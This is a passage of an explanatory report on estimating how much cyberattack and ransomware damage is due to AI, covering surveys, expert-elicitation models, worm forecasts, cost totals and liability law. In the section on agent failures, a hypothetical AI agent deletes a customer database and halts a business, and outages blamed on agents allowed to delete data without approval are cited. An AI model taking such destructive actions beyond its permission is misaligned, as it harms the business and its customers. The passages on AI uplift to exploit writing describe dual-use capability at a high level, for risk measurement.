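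AI's share can never be larger than s, and it is zero if U is 1, no matter how many attackers use AI. Both statements assume that AI does not change what the other attackers do. That assumption could be wrong if a gang that doesn't use AI buys its break-in tools from someone who does.

### What the 84% headline counted

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gave a figure that looks like s. The underlying survey found that 84% of ransomware victims had experienced attacks in which criminals used AI. The survey probably comes from Semperis, since an earlier edition of Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* had the same name. As a security company, Semperis has an interest in alarming figures.

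The 84% is a share of victims, not of attacks or losses. A firm that suffered five attacks, one of them involving AI, could count as much as a firm whose five attacks all involved AI. The victims also report the link themselves, and they rarely see the attacker's tools. "Linked" could cover anything from a chatbot that corrected the spelling in a ransom note to an AI agent that broke in by itself. In the same survey, 44% of victims reported that attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems, which is another kind of link. Anyone using the 84% needs to know which of these it includes.

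Other evidence suggests that deep involvement of AI was much rarer. The FBI recorded no AI-related ransomware losses in its 2025 complaints. In November 2026, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described a ransomware attack carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. He called it the first such case that his team at the security company Bitdefender had investigated. If agents had been running parts of most ransomware attacks, the team would probably have seen one sooner. Much of the 84% therefore likely reflects lighter help, such as writing emails, or guesswork by victims.

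Even a perfect count would leave U open. The next table takes the 84% at face value, as a share of losses.

| Damage by attackers with AI ÷ damage without it (U) | Attributable share |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 8% |
| 1.5 | 28% |
| 2.0 | 42% |
| 5.0 | 67% |

Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), a survey by another security company, comes closer to measuring U. It reports that 65% of ransomware victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026), which apparently covers the same survey, uses "say", which is more accurate because victims can't compare the attack with the same attack done without AI. The size of the effect is also unclear, since "more effective" could mean 5% or 500%.

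Counts of AI-enabled attacks have the same weakness. The security company CrowdStrike found that their number nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*). If each additional attack replaced one that the same people would have made without AI, with the same result, the increase added no damage.

Costs per attack have risen much more slowly. SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack, excluding any ransom, at $1.7 million, up 11% from $1.53 million in 2025. If AI caused the whole rise, it accounted for 10% of the 2026 recovery cost. AI's share of the damage could be lower if other factors contributed to the rise. It could also be higher, because attackers were already using AI in 2025 and AI could have increased the number of attacks, which a survey of victims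 alone cannot measure.

### Why the world without AI is hard to observe

Attackers who lack one method use another. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations hit by ransomware. Attackers got in through software flaws in 18% of cases, down from 32% a year earlier, while malicious email and phishing together accounted for half. Unless the total number of attacks rose by more than 78%, attacks through software flaws became less common. Some gangs presumably moved from flaws to email. An estimate that attributes all losses from AI-written emails to AI would include losses from attacks that the same gangs would have made through software flaws without AI.

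The Sophos figures also show that ransomware can change quickly for reasons that may have little to do with AI. For example, paying ransoms is becoming less common, which changes what gangs earn and perhaps whom they attack. A change of 14 points in one year is large enough to mask a substantial effect of AI or be mistaken for one.

The result also depends on whether defenders keep their AI in the counterfactual. Suppose the £275 million of ransomware damage would have been £200 million if nobody had AI, but only £150 million if defenders alone had it. AI as a whole then accounts for £75 million, or 27%. Attackers' use of AI accounts for £125 million, or 45%. Both figures are correct, but a company that sells AI to both sides presumably has an incentive to report the lower one.

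AI's share also depends on how soon after a new model's release one measures it. Halstead and Righetti considered AI that finds flaws in software. It helps attackers write exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) and helps defenders write patches (updates that fix flaws), but it does less to speed up users' installation of those patches. For widely used software, they think it takes two weeks to three months for 90% of users to install a patch, so they expect a new model to raise the risk for about that long. After 6 to 12 months, defenders may start to gain, as software that developers have checked with AI replaces older versions. An estimate from the first quarter after a release could therefore be much too high if applied to the whole year.

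### Comparisons that could isolate AI's effect

The simplest design compares losses before and after the release of a capable model. The release date is public, and incident counts are large enough to show a sudden rise. But attackers take time to adopt a tool, and the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the same months.

A case from before AI is a clearer example of a good natural experiment. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Attackers used them in WannaCry that May and NotPetya that June. Halstead and Righetti take this as evidence that a shortage of such tools had been holding worms back.

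The withdrawal of a model could also help analysts estimate AI's share of the damage. After a US export-control directive in June 2026, Anthropic suspended its Claude Fable model for all users. An analyst could check whether attacks fell during the suspension. But attackers could have moved to a competitor's model, and Fable had strong safeguards against cyber misuse, so any fall was probably small.

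A difference-in-differences estimate, like the one in the NotPetya study, could compare crimes that AI makes easier against crimes that it barely affects. If losses from email fraud rose from £100 million to £150 million after a model's release, while losses from cheque fraud rose from £100 million to £115 million, the estimated effect of AI would be £50 million − £15 million = £35 million.

The estimate is too high if fraudsters switch from cheques to email, because the switch reduces fraud in the comparison group (cheques) while increasing email fraud. Suppose that cheque and email fraud would each have cost £125 million without AI, or £250 million together. If they actually cost £265 million, AI added £15 million, but the method gives more than twice that.

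Controlled trials avoid these problems by assigning people at random to work with or without an AI model. If 25% of the people with the model complete a hacking task and 10% of those without it do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points with 40 people in each group, and from about 5 to 25 with 100. A trial doesn't measure how many criminals would use the model or what each successful attack would cost, and volunteers in a laboratory may differ from criminals.

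Developers can run a cheaper test by giving two models the same task. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, succeeded 181 times on the same flaws. The test had no human group, so it measures uplift over an older model, not over a person.

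Another approach is to estimate how much cheaper AI makes an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* summarises a study by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. They identified the steps that take at least 10% of an attack's resources and estimated how much AI reduces the cost of each. If a step takes 30% of the resources and AI halves its cost, the attack becomes 15% cheaper. Estimating the damage also requires knowing how many more attacks criminals make when each one costs 15% less.

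*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that there is little data on actual harm that analysts can link directly to AI, which makes it hard to check any model against events. Researchers have therefore turned to expert judgement.

### SaferAI's models of nine attacks

SaferAI, the research organisation that developed that methodology, applied it to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The paper covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Yearly damage is again the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per successful attempt. The number of attempts is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes.

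To estimate the probability of success, they split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of 14 things that hackers try to do, such as getting in, moving through the network and stealing data. An attacker has to succeed at every step in the scenario, so

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × … × P(last step given the one before)

Suppose that an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and that their probabilities of success are 50%, 60%, 80%, 70% and 90%. The attack succeeds 15% of the time. If AI raises the first probability to 70% and the second to 75%, the attack succeeds 26% of the time, or 1.75 times as often.

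The baseline probabilities come from reports of real attacks, mostly from the previous two or three years, and one cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. The study assumes that these attackers got negligible help from AI, but the data only roughly fit that assumption. By May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two tests the study uses to measure AI's hacking ability. If AI had already helped some attackers, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift is too low.

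Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and the other test, BountyBench, consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ordered the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each test. They then asked experts how likely a given step of an attack would be to succeed if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The researchers can use the answers to convert a test score into an estimate of uplift.

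They asked people these questions for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine took part in a Delphi survey, in which experts answer, discuss their answers and then answer again. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates per round, one for each combination of ten quantities and five levels of difficulty. The process took about eight weeks.

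For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. They tested it on the scenario that people had also assessed. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total damage based on the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase based on the model's. So the model-based results for the other scenarios may well be too low.

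A Bayesian network combines the experts' estimates. It is a diagram of quantities, with a probability distribution for each quantity given the ones it depends on. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's answers, multiplies the values, and repeats the process. The resulting distribution of yearly damage reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

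With the best AI of late 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs. With a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both tests, damage was significantly higher still. But the increases in seven scenarios are weak evidence that AI helps with most kinds of attack, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

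The two exceptions were espionage by leading states and ransomware against large firms. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would cause skilled attackers friction, but part of the fall comes from how the calculation treats uncertainty. For quantities, the researchers fit a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

A baseline with a best guess of 5 and a range of 1 to 100 has a mean of about 20. If the language model gives a best guess of 6 with AI and a range of 3 to 12, the mean is 6.5. The best guess has risen by a fifth, but the mean has fallen by two-thirds only because the second range is narrower. The researchers found this pattern in their results, so the two falls are not good evidence that AI reduces damage.

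They also divided each increase among the four quantities using Shapley values, which average a quantity's contribution over every order in which the quantities could change. In the ransomware example at the start of this section, the rise from 100 to 125 attacks adds £50 million if it is counted before the rise in mean loss per attack and £55 million if it is counted after. Its average contribution is £52.5 million, which leaves £22.5 million for the rise in mean loss. In the nine scenarios, no single quantity dominated, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

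The models describe what would happen if every attacker in a scenario had full use of the AI, with its safeguards removed, while defences stayed the same. This sets s to 100% in the formula. If damage doubles under these assumptions, AI's share of the damage is 50%, but the real share would be lower if only some attackers had adopted AI or if defenders had improved. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

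### Asking for the total directly

Critics of this approach would rather show experts the AI model and ask them to estimate its effect on yearly damage. Experts can then account for effects that the multiplication leaves out. For example, if attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them, and if losses grow, firms will spend more on security and attackers will run out of easy targets. Critics also point out that experts who agree on every step can still disagree about the total. Multiplying the steps, which the organisers chose, hides that disagreement.

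The SaferAI researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about, and that older research on eliciting probabilities supports splitting a question up. When experts answer only the broad question, each may have a different attack in mind, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the question. An overall estimate also does not show which step AI helps with most, which defenders need to know. The researchers concede that combining the estimates for each step may lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain. They have not tested this, and hope to use both methods.

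The critics seem right that the missing feedback matters, because it could change the total by more than any single step does. That supports adding a few broad quantities to the model, such as how the number of attackers responds to profit, but it doesn't show that experts can estimate a total in dollars. GovAI's survey on computer worms asked for both broad quantities and a dollar total.

### GovAI's worm survey

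Halstead and Righetti studied worms that spread by themselves and destroy or encrypt data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. They argue that the hardest part of making one is the "elite exploit", code that breaks into software installed on more than 10 million computers, gives the attacker a high level of control and works without the victim clicking on anything.

Respondents compared two worlds. In the baseline, AI does not improve beyond its 2025 level. In the other, a study finds that access to the best AI models enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work, and the models are free to download and have no safeguards. Respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled lone hackers, so 2,500 to 25,000 people would gain this ability. Because the baseline includes the AI of 2025, the results measure the effect of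 further progress, not the effect of AI as a whole.

The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, of whom 13 were superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and eight were cybersecurity experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, only four of them experts. With so few experts, one person's answer can move the median noticeably. Some of them had also commented on drafts of the study.

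Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk in two ways. The first multiplies, for each class of attacker, the probability that it could launch such a worm by the probability that it would want to. If pᵢ is the result for class i, then

P(at least one attack in a year) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)

Suppose that in the baseline only two classes of state pose a risk, and each has a 5% chance of carrying out an attack in a given year. The chance of an attack is then 9.75%, and at $10 billion per attack the expected damage is about $1 billion a year. If AI adds a 10% risk from lone hackers and a 5% risk from criminal groups, the chance rises to 23% and the expected damage to $2.3 billion. AI's progress accounts for the extra $1.3 billion.

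Using the respondents' probabilities and damages of $1 billion to $150 billion per worm attack, the extra expected damage was roughly $1–10 billion a year. This covers only the first major attack in a year, because later ones depend on how the world reacts. It is at most 2% of the $500 billion baseline for all cybercrime.

The second way was to ask experts and superforecasters directly for the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. With the uplift, the median expert's answer rose 3.5-fold, to 41%, and the median superforecaster's tripled, to 15%. If damage rose in the same proportion, AI's progress would account for about 70% of the risk from such worms.

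Respondents also estimated the total yearly damage from worms.

| | Baseline | With the uplift | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| Median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

Halstead and Righetti find these baselines implausible because worms of this kind have caused damage on the order of $1 billion a year since 2009. One reason the baselines are so high may be how respondents treated extreme events. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Using the midpoint of $5.5 trillion, this chance alone adds $5.5 billion a year to the estimate, more than half of the $10 billion total. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but here the difference changes the estimate by about $5 billion a year.

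This is a reason not to ask experts for a total in dollars. Asking for the chance of one event of a stated size worked better. The answers implied a baseline of about $1 billion to $2.4 billion a year, close to the historical rate. The ratios are also more consistent than the levels, all between 3 and 5. An estimator could therefore take the ratio from experts and the baseline from past losses.

The forecasts of when the uplift would arrive now look too late. The median expert expected it in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the study gives both dates for each group). Both waves of the study ended before Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. In one test, it wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the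 patch's release. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative. They think it is hard to rule out that a model like Mythos would meet their definition of uplift if it were free to download and had no safeguards.

They did not consider the definition met, because Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations that defend software. None of the exploits Anthropic described had all the features of an elite exploit either. One came close, but it worked against FreeBSD, an operating system that too few computers use for the exploit to count as elite.

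The survey's dates for the uplift are of little use after the progress of 2026. Its estimates of the uplift's effects do not depend on when the uplift arrives, but they do depend on the state of defences. Respondents assumed that everyone would get the model at once, while Mythos went to defenders first. That head start could make the estimated tripling too high for a later release. The survey's baseline, in which AI stays at its 2025 level, is no longer a realistic comparison for a new model.

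### When an AI agent fails

When an AI agent does the damage by itself, the estimator has to subtract the cost of the mistakes that a person or older software would have made in the same job. Suppose an agent handles a million refunds a year and gets 0.2% of them wrong at an average cost of £50 each, or £100,000 a year. The clerks who used to do the job got 0.5% wrong at £40 each, or £200,000 a year. About once in ten years, the agent also deletes a customer database and stops the business for a day, at a cost of £3 million.

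| | Agent | Clerks | Due to AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary year | £0.1m | £0.2m | −£0.1m |
| Year with the outage | £3.1m | £0.2m | £2.9m |
| Ten years in total | £4.0m | £2.0m | £2.0m |

AI accounts for 94% of the damage in the year of the outage but only half over ten years, and in the other nine years the agent reduces the damage. Anyone who works only from reports of failures will get a figure close to 94%, because nobody reports successful refunds. The number of tasks that agents complete is therefore as important as the number of incidents.

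The old system may have had outages too. If the clerks' software would have failed in the same way once every 20 years, the expected damage without the agent is £3.5 million over ten years, and AI's share falls to an eighth. This matters for outages like those that Alfi and Cone blamed on badly managed agents, because a company that lets an agent delete data without approval might have given the same permission to a contractor or an automated script. The company's records of outages from before it used agents are the best evidence of what would have happened without them.

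The wages the company saves by using the agent do not reduce the damage. The company would weigh them against the extra £200,000 a year when deciding, separately, whether the agent is worth using.

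## Comparing and combining the estimates

AI's share of the damage is a percentage, so converting it to money requires an estimate of the total damage. The four main methods of estimating that total measure different losses, take different amounts of time and err in different directions.

| Method | What it measures | What it needs | Time to a result | Main bias | Usual direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
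| Victim survey | Direct losses and response costs of ordinary victims | A random sample and the size of the population | About a year | Misses the few largest losses | Too low for firms, though one exaggerated answer can reverse this |
| Frequency-severity model | Yearly losses, including rare bad years | Many past incidents or insurance claims with known costs | A year or more | Public records favour large losses, and claims stop at policy limits | Too high from public records, too low from claims |
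| Event study | Private losses of listed firms | Share prices or accounts, and firms to compare with | Days for share prices, up to a year for accounts | Counts sales that rivals won | Too high for society's loss, unless other parties bear much of the cost |
| Input-output model | Lost output at suppliers and customers | A table of purchases between sectors, and the length of the outage | Weeks, or before any attack | Leaves out stocks, catching up and rivals' extra sales | Too high for short outages, too low if customers lack an essential input |

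Other estimates are based on criminals' income. Of the 27 estimates that Lukosiute and colleagues collected, some use payments into criminals' known cryptocurrency wallets and others use scammers' reported earnings. These cover only what criminals received, so they are best used as a rough lower limit on direct losses.

### Two totals for British firms

Estimates of what cyberattacks cost British firms each year differ 18-fold. DSIT's breaches survey implies about £0.8 billion if only each firm's worst incident is counted, or £2.4 billion with the factor of 3 that Lukosiute and colleagues use to include its other incidents. KPMG estimated £14.7 billion, using victim numbers from the same survey but costs from Cyentia's mostly American records.

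| | With the survey's costs | With Cyentia's costs | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms in the population | 1.43 million | 2.72 million | 1.9 |
| Share of them attacked | 6.9% | 3.1% | 0.45 |
| Firms attacked | 98,000 | 85,000 | 0.86 |
| Mean cost per firm attacked | £8,260 | £173,000 | 21 |
| Total | £0.8bn | £14.7bn | 18 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the cost per incident. The gap looks slightly larger with KPMG's headline average of £194,729. The numbers of victims are almost the same, and the small difference between them would, on its own, make the £14.7 billion total the lower of the two.

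Both victim counts come from DSIT's survey, in different years, and they agree partly because two differences between them happen to cancel out. KPMG applied the survey's rates to about 1.3 million extra firms, presumably ones without employees, which the survey does not cover. KPMG also counted only attacks that cost more than £500, which removed about half of the firms with a bad outcome.

Excluding the extra firms to match these definitions lowers the £14.7 billion to about £9 billion. If the half of victims with losses above £500 bore almost all of the survey's costs, their mean loss was about £17,000, and the gap in cost per incident shrinks from 21-fold to 10-fold. This gap is still the largest part of the disagreement.

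Neither cost is right for the whole population. Cyentia's records poorly represent attacks on tiny firms, while the survey's mean almost certainly includes no incident as large as the JLR shutdown, which alone cost more than £0.8 billion. A total of several billion pounds seems more likely than either extreme.

### A broker's £11.7 billion

The insurance broker Gallagher published a third figure, which the Centre for Economics and Business Research (CEBR) calculated in February 2026. It puts the cost of attacks in 2025 at £11.7 billion for firms with 250 or more employees. KPMG's total of £14.7 billion is similar, but only £0.9 billion of it falls on firms of that size, so the two figures do not support each other.

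CEBR estimated that 69% of 7,400 large firms had an attack, then removed the roughly 6% of those that reported no harm. That leaves about 4,800 firms at an average cost of £2.4 million each. KPMG's estimate has 1,229 large victims at £712,349 each. CEBR's number of victims is nearly four times KPMG's, and its cost per victim is more than three times KPMG's, so both matter about equally to the difference between the estimates.

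The cost per firm comes from a 2015 PwC survey that asked large organisations about their single worst breach. CEBR calls its calculation a severe-outcome scenario, so the result is better read as a bad case than as an estimate of what firms lost in 2025.

The breakdown raises further doubts. Lost trading makes up £5.4 billion, some of which rivals presumably gained. Shareholder lawsuits make up £3.7 billion, or almost £0.8 million per victim, although most British firms of this size have no listed shares. Apart from lawyers' fees, anything these lawsuits cost a company is a transfer to its shareholders.

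Even the share of costs that comes from responding to attacks depends on how response is defined. Gallagher counts £277 million for outside specialists and staff time, which is 2% of the total. Under the Home Office's definition, which includes fines and legal costs, the share would be 35%. In the sources KPMG compared, it ranges from 28% to 55%.

### The US government's comparison

Published costs per incident vary just as widely in the United States. *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), compared figures from dozens of studies. The most detailed figures came from NetDiligence's insurance claims, Advisen's public records, the security firm Risk Based Security, and a database of companies' operating losses from the software company SAS.

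| Data | Incidents | Mean | Median | Mean ÷ median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NetDiligence, published 2017 | 514 | $0.4m | $56,000 | 7 |
| Advisen, 2005–2015 | 921 | $7.8m | $250,000 | 31 |
| Advisen, 2009–2019 | 1,900 | $19.1m | $196,000 | 97 |
| Risk Based Security | 252 | $14.3m | $609,000 | 23 |
| SAS, North America | 516 | $19.9m | $1.7m | 12 |

The means differ 50-fold and the medians 30-fold. CISA thinks much of this variation comes from how each organisation collects its data. The SAS figures are high, for example, probably because large incidents get more press and are easier to find. Means can also be unstable. Between the two editions of the Advisen database in the table, the mean more than doubled while the median fell by a fifth.

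Estimates of what one incident cost one company can differ several-fold. CISA lists the cost of NotPetya to Merck as $310 million in a table and as more than $1.3 billion in a footnote, while Crosignani and colleagues used $670 million. CISA's figure for the Equifax breach is $164 million, but the later settlements came to at least $575 million. Costs build up for years after an incident, especially if there are lawsuits, so the date of an estimate matters.

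Counts of victims can be just as uncertain. The security company Symantec recorded six breaches in US public administration in 2016. Verizon's 2018 annual report, which draws on data from many organisations, lists 140 in the public sector. The British totals avoid this problem only because they come from the same survey.

CISA gives more weight to medians. A median is useful to an agency that wants to know what an ordinary breach costs, but multiplying it by the number of breaches gives the wrong total. For 140 breaches in the US public sector, the median of $132,000 gives a total of $18 million, while the mean of $13 million gives $1.8 billion. CISA treats the larger total as an extreme case. A better reason to doubt it is that the mean in the older Advisen data was only $2 million.

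### Who gains from a large number

Companies that sell security or insurance gain customers when losses look large. CISA notes that security vendors often use national totals to urge spending, without showing that their products would reduce the losses.

The clearest example is mi2g, the consultancy behind many of Johansmeyer's largest figures. Halstead and Righetti calculate that mi2g's figures imply a 46-fold rise in damage from major attacks between 1999 and 2003. Over the same years, a survey of American IT professionals by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI showed a 1.6-fold rise. If damage had grown at the survey's rate from mi2g's starting point, it would have been about $4 billion in 2003 instead of mi2g's $120 billion.

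Some of the difference may be real. The SoBig and SQL Slammer worms both struck in 2003, and a survey of a few hundred organisations can miss much of the damage from such events. But that hardly explains a 30-fold gap. Gallaher, Rowe and colleagues argued in *Economic Analysis of Cyber Security* (2006) that mi2g had a financial reason to inflate its estimates, because large ones attracted journalists and customers. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if damage estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

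A figure may be right even if its source has an incentive to exaggerate. The lowest costs in the American comparison come from insurance claims, although insurers gain from large numbers too. Researchers can also choose high figures to be cautious. Johansmeyer took the higher estimate when sources disagreed, to show that losses were modest even by that measure. His data may therefore greatly overstate the damage from some events. One of his sources puts the damage from the Melissa worm of 1999 at over $1 billion, while the worm's creator admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million.

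A firm that has been attacked may prefer a low estimate that reassures its customers, and a developer whose model helped the attackers would want the damage, or AI's share of it, to look small. There is no standard adjustment for a publisher's interests, so the sensible response in either case is to check the method.

### A procedure for combining estimates

1. Match the definitions. Decide which victims, costs and years to count, and adjust every estimate to fit before comparing them.
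2. Convert everything to one measure, such as private loss per year in 2025 pounds, using means for totals.
3. Trace each estimate to its data, and count estimates that share a source only once.
4. Give every input a range, and carry the ranges through the multiplication.
5. Report which input contributes most to the uncertainty.

Estimates can share a source without it being obvious. CISA found that Symantec's global estimate of $575 billion cites Bank of America Merrill Lynch, which refers to studies by the security company McAfee. McAfee's own 2014 estimate was $445 billion, with $575 billion as the top of its range. The average of the McAfee estimate, the Symantec estimate and Norton's estimate of $126 billion is $382 billion. Leaving out Symantec's figure, so that McAfee's work counts only once, lowers the average to $285 billion. Cyentia's costs, KPMG's total and RAND's largest model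 all use Advisen's records, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that they are accurate.

To carry the ranges through, express the uncertainty in each input as a factor f by which it could be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the factor F for the result is

ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …)

Here is the calculation for the survey's £2.4 billion. The factors are judgements. The factor for the mean cost is 3 because the mean is based on only about 150 firms.

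| Input | Best estimate | Could be out by a factor of | Share of the uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms attacked | 98,000 | 1.2 | 2% |
| Mean cost of the worst incident | £8,260 | 3 | 70% |
| All incidents relative to the worst | 3 | 2 | 28% |
| Total | £2.4bn | 3.7 | 100% |

The range is £0.7 billion to £9 billion. Multiplying all the lowest values together and all the highest values together would give £0.3 billion to £18 billion, which is too wide unless the errors tend to go in the same direction. The last column shows where better data would help. Knowing the exact number of victims would leave F at about 3.7, while knowing the mean cost to within a factor of 1.5 would cut it to 2.3.

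AI's share of the damage is one more input. If it is 20% and could be off by a factor of 2, the damage due to AI is about £0.5 billion, with a range of £0.1 billion to £2.2 billion. Much of that uncertainty is unrelated to AI and cancels out if the estimator reports only the percentage increase in damage due to AI.

Estimates that cover different victims should be added, not averaged. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's figures for the 2025 attacks on JLR, Marks & Spencer and Co-op total £1.9–2.5 billion, and a survey would probably miss all three. If a year like 2025 happens once in five years, such attacks add £0.4–0.5 billion to the average year. The Centre's figures include suppliers' losses, so the survey's total would need an allowance for these losses too before the two are added.

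### Checking someone else's figure

- Is the figure per incident, per victim or per year, and is the average a mean or a median?
- Whose loss is it, and does it include defence spending, delayed sales or transfers?
- Do the number of victims and the cost per victim describe the same kind of incident?
- How many recorded losses does the mean depend on, and how much of it comes from the largest?
- Can a reader repeat the calculation and get the published total?
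- Does the supporting evidence come from the same source?
- What does the publisher sell?
- If the figure is for AI, what does it assume the attackers would have done without it?

Comparing the total with the size of the economy also helps. The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures projected that cybercrime would cost the world $6 trillion in 2021, which is about 6% of world GDP. CISA could not find the details of the firm's method. Of the 12 very large incidents CISA examined, nine cost the victim less than 1% of a year's revenue. For the projection to be right, the world would have had to lose a larger share of its income than most of those companies lost of their revenue.

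## Using the estimates to set liability

An economist can estimate the total damage due to AI without knowing which victims would have escaped if the attackers had not had AI, but a court usually can't award damages until a particular victim proves that it would have escaped, or at least lost less.

### What a victim has to prove

In a negligence claim, the victim first has to show but-for causation, meaning that it would not have suffered the loss if the defendant had not been careless. This is the same counterfactual as before, applied to a single firm. The civil standard of proof is "more likely than not", a probability above 50%.

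The harm must also have been foreseeable. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's request that a court dismiss a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Damage forecasts could become evidence of whether a harm was foreseeable. A developer whose own forecast gave a 15% chance of a $10 billion worm could hardly call such a worm unforeseeable. This may discourage developers from commissioning forecasts.

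When a criminal misuses a model, the crime also comes between the developer's conduct and the victim's loss. Courts have often treated a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, but not when the defendant's job was to guard against that crime. In 1970, for example, the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable for a yacht that young offenders damaged after escaping from their guards. A developer that removed a model's safeguards would therefore probably be easier to hold liable than one whose safeguards a hacker defeated.

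In practice, the company that was attacked usually pays. Surnow notes that after a ransomware attack, several government bodies sued Change Healthcare for failing to protect patients' data. SolarWinds was not held liable for the 2020 attack that spread through its software, and Anthropic faced no repercussions after attackers used Claude for espionage in 2025. Surnow compares AI developers with gun makers in the United States, who are generally immune from liability for gun deaths unless they knowingly break sales rules.

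Many legal systems also restrict claims for purely economic loss, which is lost money that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to its property. In *Spartan Steel*, a 1973 English case, a contractor cut the power cable to a steelworks. The court awarded £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but nothing for the £1,767 of profit on four more batches that the steelworks could not make without power. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that lost trade when a gas leak drove away thousands of residents. French law has no general rule of this kind.

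Under such a rule, the boiler factory's suppliers and customers would get nothing. The factory might get its £3.4 million if the court treated locked files as damaged property, but the law on this is unsettled in many places. Excluding the suppliers and customers can bring the developer's bill closer to society's loss, though it looks unfair. A developer that compensated everyone who lost money would pay £2 million more than society lost, because rivals gained that amount.

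### Liability when AI's share is 27%

Suppose the 125 ransomware victims from the earlier example all sue one developer, whose model the gangs used. The victims lost £275 million, of which £75 million, or 27%, was due to AI. If each victim has to prove that AI was more likely than not the cause of its loss, all 125 fail and the developer pays nothing. If liability is proportional instead, the developer pays 27% of each loss, which is £0.6 million for the average victim and £75 million in total.

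| AI's share of the damage | Damage due to AI | Paid if causation must be more likely than not | Paid in proportion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27% | £75m | 0 | £75m |
| 45% | £125m | 0 | £125m |
| 60% | £165m | £275m | £165m |

The usual rule charges too little when the probability that AI caused the harm is below 50% and too much when it is above. Proportional liability gets the total right but pays most victims the wrong amount, because it compensates many firms that AI barely harmed. It would also bring many more claims to court.

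The 27% is a share of losses, but a court would want the probability that a victim would not have been attacked without AI. Attacks rose from 100 to 125, so that probability is only 20% for a victim picked at random. The rest of the 27% comes from the rise in the mean loss from £2.0 million to £2.2 million. A victim could in principle claim that extra £0.2 million, but would have to show that AI had raised its own loss.

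Evidence about the particular attack can improve a victim's chances. In the example, gangs that used AI did 1.5 times as much damage as they would have done without it, so proving that the gang used AI raises the share from 27% to only 1 − (1 ÷ 1.5), or 33%. For the share to pass 50%, AI would have to more than double the damage. Some American judges use the same arithmetic in suits over drugs and chemicals, looking for studies that show exposure more than doubled the risk of disease. The developer's logs could be better evidence, for instance if they showed a gang failing for weeks until the model wrote a working exploit.

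Courts have accepted proportional liability in a few kinds of case. In *Sindell* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women harmed by the drug DES sue its makers, each paying according to its market share, because the women could not show whose pills their mothers had taken. The same approach could help a victim who knows that the attackers used AI but not whose AI it was, though it does not help with the harder question of whether AI made any difference. *Gregg v Scott* (2005) is closer to that question. A late diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of recovery from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords awarded him nothing.

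### What each method is good for in law

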